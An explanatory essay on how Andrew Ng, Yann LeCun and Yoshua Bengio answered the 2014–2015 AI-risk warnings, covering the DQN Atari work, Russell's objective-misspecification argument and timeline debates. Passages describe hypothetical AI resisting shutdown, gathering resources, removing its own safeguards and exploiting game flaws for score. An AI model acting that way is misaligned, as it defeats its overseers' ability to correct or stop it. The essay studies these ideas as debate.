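# Deep-learning researchers' dismissals of AI risk warnings in 2014–2015, and what they show about what triggered the warnings

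## What were the AI-risk warnings of 2014–2015, and what had deep learning achieved by then?

In 2014 and 2015 several famous people warned in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might end or permanently harm humanity. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates received the most press coverage. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the case at book length in *Superintelligence*, his word for an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. The warnings were about future superintelligent machines, or at least human-level AI, which could do nearly everything a person can do intellectually. Bostrom calls a danger on this scale an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

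No such machine existed at the time. But deep learning, a branch of AI, had produced a series of striking results since 2012, and several of its leading researchers called the fears premature or misplaced.

### Deep learning and the ImageNet win

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program made of simple units, each of which takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. In a network for images, the first layer receives the pixels, and later layers respond to increasingly abstract features, from edges to whole objects. The network learns these features in training, so nobody has to write them by hand. Training begins with random weights. The training program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out which way to adjust each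 weight to reduce the error, and repeats this over very many examples.

The method was decades old by 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used it to beat the other entrants by a wide margin in ImageNet, a competition in which programs sort photographs into categories. Their win was a capability result, meaning a published or demonstrated advance in what AI systems can do. For the next such result, a program that played video games, researchers at the London start-up DeepMind used the Toronto group's code for running image networks on graphics processors. They cropped the game screens to a square because that code required square pictures.

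### The Atari system

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, December 2013) described that program. It learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, from the picture on the screen. The picture alone does not show which move is right, so the DeepMind team used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward, in this case the change in the game's score.

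The network takes in the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and puts out one number for each possible action. That number, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates how many points the player will collect from situation $s$ onward after taking action $a$. Most of the time the program picks the action with the highest estimate. Sometimes it picks at random, since otherwise it would never find out what the other actions lead to. It stores each move and its outcome, draws random batches from this store, and for each stored move adjusts the weights so that the estimate comes closer to

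$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the points the move earned, $s'$ is the situation it led to, and $\gamma$ is a discount, slightly below 1, that makes later points count for a little less. Put in words, a move is worth the points it brings now plus the value of the best move available next. The random draws matter because successive screens look so alike that learning from them in order can make the estimates run out of control.

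Mnih and colleagues used the same design and training parameters for seven games. The program beat an expert human player on three of them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, it averaged 168 points to the human's 31. In the submarine game Seaquest, it averaged 1,705 to the human's 28,010, and it also fell far short on Q\*bert and Space Invaders. The researchers attributed these failures to the need for strategies that extend over a long time.

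Specialists were still surprised. Plaat (2026), who had worked on game programs since his student days, recalls in his textbook *Learning to Play* that most people in the field had thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful in games, and that a series of master's theses had seemed to confirm this.

The fuller version, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in February 2015. Across 49 games, the system beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 and scored above 75% on 29, on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester's score is 100%. The paper used 75% as its threshold for "human-level", a much narrower sense of the phrase than in "human-level AI". The most quoted behaviour again came from Breakout. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, described how the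 program learned to dig a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could bounce around behind it and knock out bricks from the back.

The system's limits were just as plain in the paper. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so the one that mastered Breakout could not play Pong. Each network got about 38 days' worth of play, while the human tester got roughly two hours of practice but already knew what a ball and a wall are. Of the 49 games, the system did worst relative to the human on Montezuma's Revenge, where points come rarely and only after long sequences of correct moves. It almost never stumbled on a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. That game was not solved until November 2018, when Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced a new algorithm for problems of this type in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore*.

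### Timeline, 2012–2015

- 2012: Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton win the ImageNet competition with a deep network.
- December 2013: DeepMind's researchers post the Atari preprint, with seven games.
- 27 January 2014: Google confirms that it has bought DeepMind. It does not disclose the price, which press reports put at $400–500 million, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014).
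- 1 May 2014: Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in an opinion article for the British newspaper The Independent, call success in creating AI potentially "the biggest event in human history" and add that "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".
- June 2014: Musk tells the television channel CNBC that he likes to "keep an eye on" AI through his investments, a remark that The Conversation later recalled.
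- Summer 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain. The US edition follows on 1 September.
- 3 August 2014: Musk recommends the book on Twitter, in a message that Business Insider (2014) reprinted: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes."
- 24 October 2014: Musk tells an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that AI is probably humanity's "biggest existential threat", and likens developing it to "summoning the demon", as Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported.
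- November 2014: Musk writes on the science website Edge that "something seriously dangerous" could happen within five years, ten at most. The comment soon disappears from the site, but International Business Times, in *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, preserved the text.
- 2 December 2014: Hawking speaks to the BBC, in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."
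- 28 January 2015: Gates, answering questions on the website Reddit, writes: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He agrees with Musk and does not "understand why some people are not concerned", as Quartz, in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, reported.
- 26 February 2015: *Nature* publishes the Atari paper, with 49 games.

All the famous statements came before the *Nature* paper, so anyone outside the field who reacted to the Atari system in 2014 was responding to the seven-game preprint, a demonstration, or the sum Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind. The preprint and the purchase came within two months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Not all early coverage of the purchase was alarming. About a week after the deal, Kopytoff (2014) presented it in Fortune as a way for Google to predict what its users want.

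The warnings contain little about deep learning. Hawking and colleagues listed self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri as recent landmarks, but did not mention ImageNet or Atari. Three of the best-known lines were answers to questions. Hawking was answering a BBC question about an upgrade to the software he used to speak. Musk used the phrase "existential threat" in reply to a member of the MIT audience, according to Live Science (2014). Gates was replying to a Reddit user who had asked how much of an "existential threat" machine superintelligence would be, so at least some of the public already knew the idea by January 2015.

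Musk is the exception, because in the vanished Edge comment he tied his alarm to the pace of work in the laboratories. He wrote that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast it was. He had that exposure as an early investor in the company, but Fortune (2017) reported that he invested because he was worried about AI. If that is right, he was worried before Google bought DeepMind and before Bostrom's book came out, and what he saw at the company can only have strengthened his concern.

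### The argument behind the warnings

The argument behind these warnings doesn't require a machine that is conscious or hates anyone, though newspapers tended to illustrate the stories with the Terminator and Musk brought up the film himself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote a standard AI textbook and was one of Hawking's co-authors in The Independent. In a short version of the argument, which AI Impacts quotes in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he wrote that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

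"High-quality" has a technical meaning in that sentence. Designers give a system a utility function $U$, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the system picks the action with the highest expected $U$. The better it is at this, the higher the quality of its decisions, whatever $U$ is. People cannot write down everything they value, so $U$ will probably leave something out, and a system that is good at maximising $U$ will give up any amount of the missing thing for a small gain in $U$. A sufficiently capable system will also tend to keep itself running and gather resources, because doing so makes almost any goal easier to reach. The stock example, which an essay on Edge repeats, is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It invents advanced technology and uses it to turn all the matter within reach into paper clips.

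The Atari program is a harmless instance of the same set-up, since the formula for $y$ above contains only points. Russell used the system as an example in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2015), explaining that its designers give it a score and it works to increase that score. He preferred an approach in which a machine watches what people do and tries to infer what they value, so that a household robot would learn from its owner's morning routine that coffee matters. Mnih and colleagues mention a small sign of the trouble even on the Atari. Their preprint reports that an earlier game-playing method had, under some training conditions, raised its scores by exploiting design flaws in several of the games.

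Hawking also warned about self-improvement. He told the BBC that an AI that could redesign itself "would take off on its own", and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. The article in The Independent traces this idea to the mathematician Irving Good in 1965, so it did not come from the ImageNet results.

Both strands describe what a very capable system would do, but not how soon anyone will build one. The people who issued the warnings differed widely on timing. Musk gave five to ten years in his comment. Gates expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, and thought their intelligence would become a concern "a few decades after that". A critic could accept the whole argument about goals and still call the alarm premature, though that objection is easier to make against Musk than against Gates.

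### Trigger, justification and the puzzle

A trigger is an event without which the concern would not have spread when it did, and a justification is a reason that supports the concern. Either can occur without the other. A film about an asteroid strike may set off public worry without adding anything to what astronomers know about asteroids, while an astronomer's new orbit calculation may be an excellent reason for worry and go unread. For AI, the candidate triggers include the capability results, the news of Google's money, and Bostrom's book. Edge's editor, John Brockman, gave the book part of the credit when he introduced Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*. Whether the warnings were justified is a separate question.

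The dismissals were public statements that the warnings were wrong, premature or a distraction. They seem at first sight to bear on what triggered the warnings, because if capability results were the trigger, one would expect the people who understood those results best to worry first. Hawking, Musk and Gates did not build or publish AI systems. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun were working on neural networks at the time, yet Ng compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and LeCun objected to the warnings too.

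The contrast is less clear than those names suggest. Russell, a practitioner though not in deep learning, helped write the first warning on the timeline. In January 2015, AI researchers also signed an open letter on AI safety. It is therefore not yet clear whether the people closest to the results were the least alarmed. Even if they were, their calm would be direct evidence only of how they themselves interpreted the results. A physicist or an investor could have interpreted the same results differently, or have heard of them only through the price of a company.

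## What did Andrew Ng mean by "overpopulation on Mars", and does the comparison hold?

Andrew Ng's comparison of AI risk with overpopulation on Mars became one of the best-known dismissals of the warnings. Ng had taught AI at Stanford University, led the Google Brain project and co-founded Coursera before he became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu in 2014. In 2012, his team at Google gave 10 million YouTube videos to a neural network running on 16,000 processors, and it began to pick out cats on its own, according to strategy+business' *An Advocate of Deep Learning*. He made the Mars comparison at least five times between 2015 and 2017, and the changes in his wording affected what he was claiming.

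### How the remark changed

On 2 February 2015, five days after Gates's answers on Reddit, the technology magazine Backchannel published an interview with Ng, *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks* (Garling, 2015). Garling spoke to him after a talk at a deep-learning conference in San Francisco, then asked him by email whether he saw AI as a potential threat. Ng replied that fears about "evil killer robots" were overblown and that software can become more intelligent without becoming sentient. He called the hype "an unnecessary distraction" from what automation might do to jobs, and he did not mention Mars.

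The comparison appeared later that month in an interview with the news site Fusion. The interview is still online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, and Siegel (2015) linked to it on the robotics site Robohub on 27 February. Ng seems to have used the comparison there for the first time. He often spoke in public, so he may have tried it on an audience earlier, but he did not use it in the email, where it would have been an obvious point to make.

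Ng told Fusion that he did not "work on preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, a Mars colony might be so crowded and polluted that people were dying, and someone might ask how he could not care about them. He answered that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might likewise come in hundreds or thousands of years, but it was too far away for him to know how to work on it. In this version, the comparison explains a researcher's choice of topic. Ng grants that the harm could be serious one day but denies that anyone can do much about it yet.

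In March 2015 Ng gave a keynote at Nvidia's GPU Technology Conference. According to the abstract (insideHPC, 2015), he would separate hype from reality now that people linked deep learning with "everything from world peace to evil killer robots". On 19 March the news site The Register ran the headline "Fearing a rise of killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Russell cites it as his source for the remark in *Human Compatible* (2019). The headline is probably based on the keynote, and an editor may have shortened Ng's words. According to the quotation site Quotewise, the physicist Max Tegmark later attributed the same wording to Ng and called it the "techno-skeptic position".

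A Wired interview from that spring, *Why 'Deep Learning' Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines* (2015), falls in between. It was in circulation by 6 May. Garling asked Ng for the most valid reason to worry about destructive AI. Ng said that he did not *worry* about AI turning evil, whereas he had told Fusion that he did not *work* on it. He again reasoned that people had never set foot on Mars, so "how can we productively worry about this problem now?"

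By 9 March 2016, Ng had shortened the comparison to one sentence. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a conference in San Francisco (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an undated Quora answer from his Baidu years, he used nearly the same sentence about "evil superintelligence" and added that leaders were misallocating resources "to address a phantom". In a talk at Stanford in early 2017, he softened the comparison to "a little bit like" (Lynch, 2017). *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) quotes a version that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". Russell reports that Ng eventually moved the overpopulation from Mars to Alpha Centauri. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* for a US Senate forum, he still called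 fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped".

In the Fusion interview Ng talked about working on the danger, but the 2016 sentence is about worrying. Someone can be right to fear a danger even when they can do nothing useful about it, as with an illness that has no treatment. A reader who knows only the 2016 sentence will take Ng to mean that the danger is silly, and will miss the interview's argument about when research is useful.

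The short version left out Ng's reasoning, but his opinion stayed roughly the same. In the email, which came before any mention of Mars, he already called the fears overblown. In the Fusion interview, he said that he saw no "realistic path" from the software of the day to software that turns evil. On the day in March 2016 when he gave the bluntest version, he also said that he did not object to people starting committees on the subject, although he did not want to sit on one. He seems to have believed all along that the danger was remote and that work on it was pointless for now.

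### Human-level AI in hundreds of years

Ng makes four claims in his answers: human-level AI may be hundreds of years away, intelligence is not sentience, nobody knows how to do useful work on the problem today, and job loss is the nearer harm. Only the claim about sentience doesn't depend at all on when human-level AI arrives. Job loss is the nearer harm only if it comes before human-level AI. Whether useful work is possible today depends only partly on the date, since researchers can sometimes make progress on a distant problem or be unable to make any on a close one.

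Ng gave evidence for the forecast itself. When the Fusion reporter asked him to project progress forty years ahead, he answered that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". He pointed to English-to-Chinese translation systems, which had by then gone through nearly every text that exists in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people learn a language very differently from the way the programs do.

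Ng explained the technical side of his view in a September 2015 interview with Harris (2015), *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*. He said that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from many examples of inputs paired with correct outputs, then produces outputs for new inputs. It may learn to label emails as spam, for example, or to transcribe recordings. Ng called this "such a narrow form of learning". People also learn by looking around, without being given the answers, and he considered computers' algorithms for that "incredibly rudimentary". He was in a good position to judge, since his cat-finding network had learned that way. In February, Garling had asked him whether a program that recognises a jumping dog could also grasp that the dog is doing a trick for a treat. Ng replied that learning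 concepts would be hard, and that nobody had found the right way to handle time in video.

All this is good evidence that deep learning in 2015 was missing something, but much weaker evidence about when it would reach a person's level. A method that needs far more data than a person does can still reach that level if somebody supplies the data and the computers, and Ng thought that data and computers drove progress. He often compared AI to a rocket, with large computers as the engine and data as the fuel, and he told Harris that the engines were catching up with the fuel supply. In 2019 Russell wrote that machines matched or exceeded people at translation by some measures.

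Ng's description also leaves out the Atari program, which learned from the score and had no $Y$ to copy. Such a system matters little in an account of AI based on economic value, but the warnings were about what machines might become able to do. The Fusion interview was online by the day after *Nature* published the Atari paper, and neither Ng nor the reporter mentioned the program.

If new ideas are missing, the date depends on when somebody has them. Russell uses nuclear energy to show how hard that is to foresee. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in The Times the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One case is weak evidence of how often experts underestimate progress, and Russell's book also describes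 experts who overestimated it. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that founded AI expected a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language.

Both cases are evidence against confident forecasts, and Ng was not very confident himself. He wrote on Quora that everyone in his field hoped for a breakthrough and that nobody could predict one. In the Wired interview he said, "I don't know what's going to happen five years from now." If he couldn't predict the next five years, he had little basis for ruling out human-level AI in thirty or fifty years.

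The warnings did not depend on advanced AI arriving soon either. As Russell points out, Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not assume a big breakthrough was close. Russell's own estimate was about eighty years, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes from Russell's book in *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020). Ng's forecast is a real objection to Musk's timeline of five to ten years, but it leaves open whether eighty years ahead, on Russell's estimate, is too early to start preparing.

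### Intelligence and sentience

Ng was right that a program can become more intelligent without becoming sentient. That was a fair answer to newspapers that illustrated AI stories with the Terminator, and to the Fusion reporter, who had asked whether he foresaw sentient AI. But the argument behind the warnings does not involve sentience, so his point does not rebut it, whether human-level AI is ten years away or five hundred.

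Russell points out in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that a machine could resist being switched off without any wish to live, because having an objective is enough. Hawking made a similar point in Reddit answers reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. In his example, people who flood a valley have nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill there, "too bad for the ants".

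Ng kept describing the danger as software that "turns evil". When Garling asked him for the most valid reason to worry, he answered that a computer might turn evil hundreds of years from now, and did not address the strongest form of the argument. Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a regular subject, criticized the same wording in a thread called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"). One objected that AIs do not turn evil, and another that the problem is a gap between what the programmers wrote and what they value. LeCun's objection, that intelligence does not come with a drive for power, is closer to the real dispute.

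### Is it too early to do anything useful?

The best defence of Ng comes from the same thread, where a commenter objected to the word "disses" in the thread's original title. Ng had said that he did not know how to work on the problem productively, which the commenter thought accurate "even after looking into the issue". On this reading, Ng was talking about the problem's tractability, meaning how much good an hour of work on it does, and not its severity. Another participant replied that working on overpopulation on Mars would be absurd because several other things have to happen first, so Ng was suggesting that worrying about AI is absurd too. The participant expected the remark to push AI risk back towards being a "weird problem only weird people will spend time worrying about".

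Both readings fit what he said. He gave tractability as his reason, and the ridicule comes from the example he chose to illustrate it.

Russell objects that the comparison relies on the intuition that nobody would try to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already putting huge resources into more capable AI. He writes that a closer comparison would be planning to move all of humanity to Mars with "no consideration for what we might breathe, drink, or eat". He adds, half joking, that Mars can support nobody, so a single astronaut would overpopulate it. By that measure, the groups that want to send a few people there are already worrying about overpopulation, which is why they are developing life-support systems.

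The reply challenges the idea that nobody is bringing the danger closer. Ng's own rocket comparison makes the reply harder for him to reject, since in the Wired interview he described AI as a rocket under construction directly after saying that nobody had set foot on Mars. Overpopulation is also a reassuring example because it happens slowly, and colonists could watch it happen and stop the next ship. The later promise of "plenty of time to figure it out" assumes that AI would also leave people time to notice a problem and respond. A machine that improves itself, as Hawking and Good imagined, might give far less warning, and one that has a reason to prevent its own shutdown would be harder to correct afterwards.

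But Russell's version doesn't answer the tractability point. Engineers who design life support for a spacecraft know roughly its size, crew and route. Ng could accept the new analogy and reply that in 2015 nobody knew the equivalent details about future AI.

Russell's more general reply concerns preparation time. The right moment to start depends on when the problem will arrive and on how long a solution takes. If $A$ is the number of years until human-level AI and $P$ the number of years needed to make it safe, the work can wait for at most

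$$A - P$$

years. Take invented figures. With $A = 300$ and $P = 30$, researchers can do something else for 270 years. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that $A$ is only 40, then in that case they have ten years, and they will not know in advance which case they are in. Russell's illustration is an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068, because nobody could say beforehand how long a defence would take to build. NASA already works on asteroid defence, although it knows of no object that poses a significant risk in the next hundred years.

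Hanson thinks the asteroid is the wrong comparison, because astronomers know what an asteroid is and what it does when it lands. With AI, he writes, the warning is that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with us in some way at some future time. He compares it to hearing in the year 1500 that nuclear weapons are possible, when the best response would have been to gather general resources and wait to learn more. Engineers have almost always waited for fairly concrete designs before working on specific failures, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. This is a stronger version of Ng's argument, without the ridicule. Early years of work do not count towards $P$ if nobody can yet use the results.

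On this view, the total time until human-level AI matters less than the gap between researchers seeing roughly how such a system will work and somebody building it. Hanson expects people to know a lot more a decade before it is built. Russell thinks that superintelligent AI could arrive quite suddenly if only one breakthrough were missing, but he is fairly confident that several are, which leaves some time. Neither of them can measure the gap in advance. If it is shorter than $P$, waiting for the design means starting too late, even if human-level AI is a century away.

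Ng's translation example gives more support to the idea that early safety work is useless than it gave to his forecast. If human-level AI needs algorithms that nobody has invented, safety measures for present algorithms may not carry over. Russell would answer that the main problem lies in the objective, and that it arises for any system that pursues a fixed one. In the article on the sceptics he notes that reinforcement-learning methods accept any reward signal, so a better algorithm does nothing to repair a bad goal. He proposed a machine that infers what people value from their behaviour, and researchers could begin work on that with the methods of 2015. So there was work to do, but the results might not apply to a machine built decades later, and Hanson's doubt on that point stands.

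### Job loss as the nearer harm

Ng was consistently more worried about jobs. In the email to Backchannel he pointed to the 3.5 million US truck drivers whose jobs self-driving vehicles might affect, and asked government and business leaders for "a serious conversation". He told Fusion that smart machines might displace workers much faster than industrialisation had displaced farm labour. By March 2016, Higginbotham reported, he expected AI to replace jobs "in the next couple of years". He suggested a basic income or, because he doubted that the United States was ready for one, paying people to study. According to Lynch, he complained in his Stanford talk that people were using the hype about evil AI to whitewash the issue of jobs.

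A later, larger harm can be real even if a nearer one deserves attention first. Ng's ranking counts against the warnings only if concern about superintelligence takes attention or money that would otherwise go to workers. He asserted this when he spoke of a distraction and of misallocated resources, but neither the email nor the Quora answer names a programme that lost attention or money.

Ng's own timetable is also hard to reconcile with his objection that it is too soon to prepare for superintelligence. In the Wired interview he said that self-driving cars were further off than most people thought, and he sided with those who expected gradual progress, perhaps over twenty years. The email mentions truck drivers' jobs "if we ever manage to develop" such cars. So Ng wanted leaders to start preparing for a harm that depended on a technology he thought might be two decades away. He could defend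 the difference by arguing that preparing for job losses involves familiar policies, such as retraining and income support, whereas he could not say what preparing for superintelligence would involve.

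## What did Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues object to?

On Google+, Ng shared an article about his views and wrote that thoughtful researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, had criticised the hype about superintelligence. Enough had done so, he wrote, that he hoped "we can finally lay that argument to rest". Both men had worked on neural networks since long before the ImageNet win. LeCun ran Facebook's AI laboratory and taught at New York University, and Bengio led the machine-learning laboratory at the University of Montreal. They agreed with Ng that human-level AI was a long way off, but they also said that people should already be thinking about the dangers, and both signed the open letter of January 2015.

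### LeCun, 2014–2016

LeCun had stated much of his position before the warnings began. In February 2014, ten weeks before the article in The Independent, Piatetsky (2014) asked him in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* whether AI would reach the "singularity". This is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's name for a coming period of explosive progress driven by machines. LeCun replied, "We will have intelligent machines. It's clearly a matter of time," and he expected them eventually to rival humans.

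He gave no date, because AI researchers had often underestimated the difficulty. He said a researcher with a new technique feels like a driver on an open highway, but is really driving through thick fog in a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He listed five earlier approaches that had raised wild hopes and then caused a backlash, and said deep learning might be next. This history is good evidence against confident short forecasts, such as Musk's five to ten years, but weaker evidence for a long wait, because researchers who can't see the obstacles ahead also can't tell how close they are to the goal.

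LeCun's objection to the singularity was about the shape of the growth curve. Let $x$ stand for what machines can do. Exponential growth follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx$$

so that the more capable machines are, the faster they improve. LeCun thought that progress might follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, for which the standard equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

The extra factor acts as friction and stops growth at the ceiling $K$. While $x$ is small compared with $K$, the factor is close to 1, and nobody living through the early part of the curve can tell it from an exponential. He added that a singularity requires a curve steeper than an exponential, one that reaches infinity at a definite date, and that futurists seemed to assume there would be no friction.

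This is a sound reply to Kurzweil but a weak one to Bostrom or Russell. Their argument requires machines well above human ability, not infinitely capable ones, so it depends on how high $K$ is. LeCun himself forecast that $K$ would be at about the human level or higher, and he gave no reason why progress should stop at the human level.

On 15 May 2014, two weeks after the article in The Independent, LeCun took questions on Reddit. One user asked about the Friendly AI project of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research on keeping superintelligent machines safe. LeCun answered that machines were still "very, very far" from being intelligent enough to present an existential risk, so there was time to think about it. He added, "But it's a problem we have to take very seriously," as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology. In another answer he said that AI would be neither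 more nor less disruptive than indoor plumbing, vaccines or the car had been. The two answers are hard to reconcile, unless he had nearer and weaker systems in mind for the second.

In January 2015, days after Gates's remarks, the journalist Erik Sofge published LeCun's answers in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*. LeCun was less dismissive than the headline suggests. He called Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted", and said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it, design precautionary measures, and establish guidelines". The psychiatrist Scott Alexander reprinted this answer in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. LeCun cited as a precedent the bioethics panels of the 1970s and 1980s, which began work before genetic engineering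 was widely used, and he thought there was "quite a bit of time".

He was less generous to people who ask what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards. He said most of them were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the safeguards would hold.

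In the print version that followed in March, Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* reports LeCun as stressing that human-level AI is a difficult, "if not hopeless", goal. That phrasing is the magazine's, and it conflicts with what LeCun had told Piatetsky in his own words, which are the better guide to his view.

LeCun's best-known line comes from an interview with Lee Gomes for IEEE Spectrum in February 2015. LeCun said that some things are "so far out that we can write science fiction about it", with no reason to worry about them now. Alexander cites the line as LeCun's view of the singularity, but LeCun was answering a narrower question. In the exchange, which the Rough Type blog post *Brains, real and metaphorical* reproduces, Gomes said that LeCun surely did not expect people to be downloading their consciousness into computers in thirty years.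 "Not anytime soon," LeCun answered. When Gomes suggested "or ever", LeCun replied that one can't say never, and then made the remark about science fiction. The line is therefore poor evidence of what he thought about AI risk. In the same interview he gave an innocent explanation of why people such as Musk raise the subject. He said that anyone with that much money and influence has to plan for technology ten to thirty years ahead, and so ends up thinking about AI and ethics.

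LeCun was blunter a year later. In a Facebook post of February 2016, he wrote that an "AI Apocalypse" was extremely unlikely and that if there was any risk, it "wouldn't be for another few decades". He enclosed the post in mock computer code that labelled it as not really serious. Muehlhauser (2016) took only the later part as a joke and answered the rest in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*. Luke Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, until 2015. He wrote that he and Bostrom had been saying "a few decades" all along, but "LeCun phrases this as though he's disagreeing with someone".

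Muehlhauser was right about timing. LeCun's figure of a few decades was no longer than Gates had suggested and well short of Russell's later estimate of eighty years, though LeCun meant it as a minimum. He disagreed with Bostrom and Russell mainly about how likely the danger was and how much to do about it in the meantime. According to one listener's summary of a recorded talk, he agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once human-level AI was near. Until then he wanted people to talk about them but not act, partly because he thought the public already overestimated the risk.

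MIRI, the institute Muehlhauser had led, cites a precedent for acting early. Computer-security researchers successfully studied covert channels, hidden routes by which a program can leak information, decades before anyone caught an attacker using one. MIRI concedes that nobody knows whether early work on AI will prove as useful. Alexander thought the two sides barely disagreed, since both wanted a few bright people working on the preliminary problems and neither wanted panic or a ban on research. That fits LeCun's position in January 2015, when he asked for precautionary measures, better than it fits the Facebook post.

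### Bengio and the missing science

Bengio spoke more cautiously than LeCun and was more worried about the effects of the warnings. In 2012 he said that a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, but added "ask me again in 10 years", according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024). When Sofge asked him in January 2015 about Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, he answered about the present, which Sofge described as doing so "without slamming the door on the future unknown".

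In the March version of the Popular Science article, he said people in his field were troubled by "the fear-mongering that is happening". He feared it would confuse the public and put off investors and students. He also feared violence, because some people believed the claims of extreme danger and "might take people like us as targets".

Bengio gave the fullest statement of his view at the time in an interview with MIT Technology Review, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016). Asked whether researchers might accidentally "unleash the demon", he said that nobody had suddenly found a magical recipe. He said the recent results rested on many years of small steps, including mundane ones such as more data and faster computers, and that people underestimated "how much more science needs to be done". He objected to companies that claimed AI was almost here, and to the story of a lone inventor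 whose idea brings AI overnight, which he thought journalists liked to tell.

Knight then asked about machines that improve themselves, and Bengio replied, "It's not how AI is built these days." He said a learning program does get better, but only slowly, from millions of examples and in one specialised area, and it does not rewrite its own code.

Like Ng, he said that machines still lacked a way of learning without labelled examples, which his laboratory was working on. His test for language was whether a machine could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it. He said machines were "still far from that", and he expected that getting there would require combining deep learning with reasoning and logic, perhaps with help from neuroscience.

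All of this describes the methods of 2016, which Bengio knew about as well as anyone, but he had been asked about the future. A LessWrong reader made a similar point in the discussion of V_V's (2016) post, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*. The reader thought that Bengio had dealt thoroughly with *imminent* extinction but had passed over later extinction. Bengio's point about self-improvement has a similar gap, because the danger may not depend on self-improvement. Krakovna (2015) had discussed that case two months earlier for the Future of Life Institute, in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*. Bengio was still reasoning from current methods in the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, where, as AI Impacts records, he called the scenarios incompatible with "how we build AI right now".

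When Knight suggested that it was still important to think about the consequences, Bengio agreed: "Absolutely. We ought to be talking about these things." He was more worried about job losses and about misuse in the foreseeable future, such as military uses and advertising clever enough to manipulate people. In the LessWrong thread, Krakovna wrote that Bengio and LeCun approved of work on long-term safety, whereas Ng thought it useless to predict more than five years ahead. By October 2025, Bengio was warning of human extinction, as Fortune (2025) reported.

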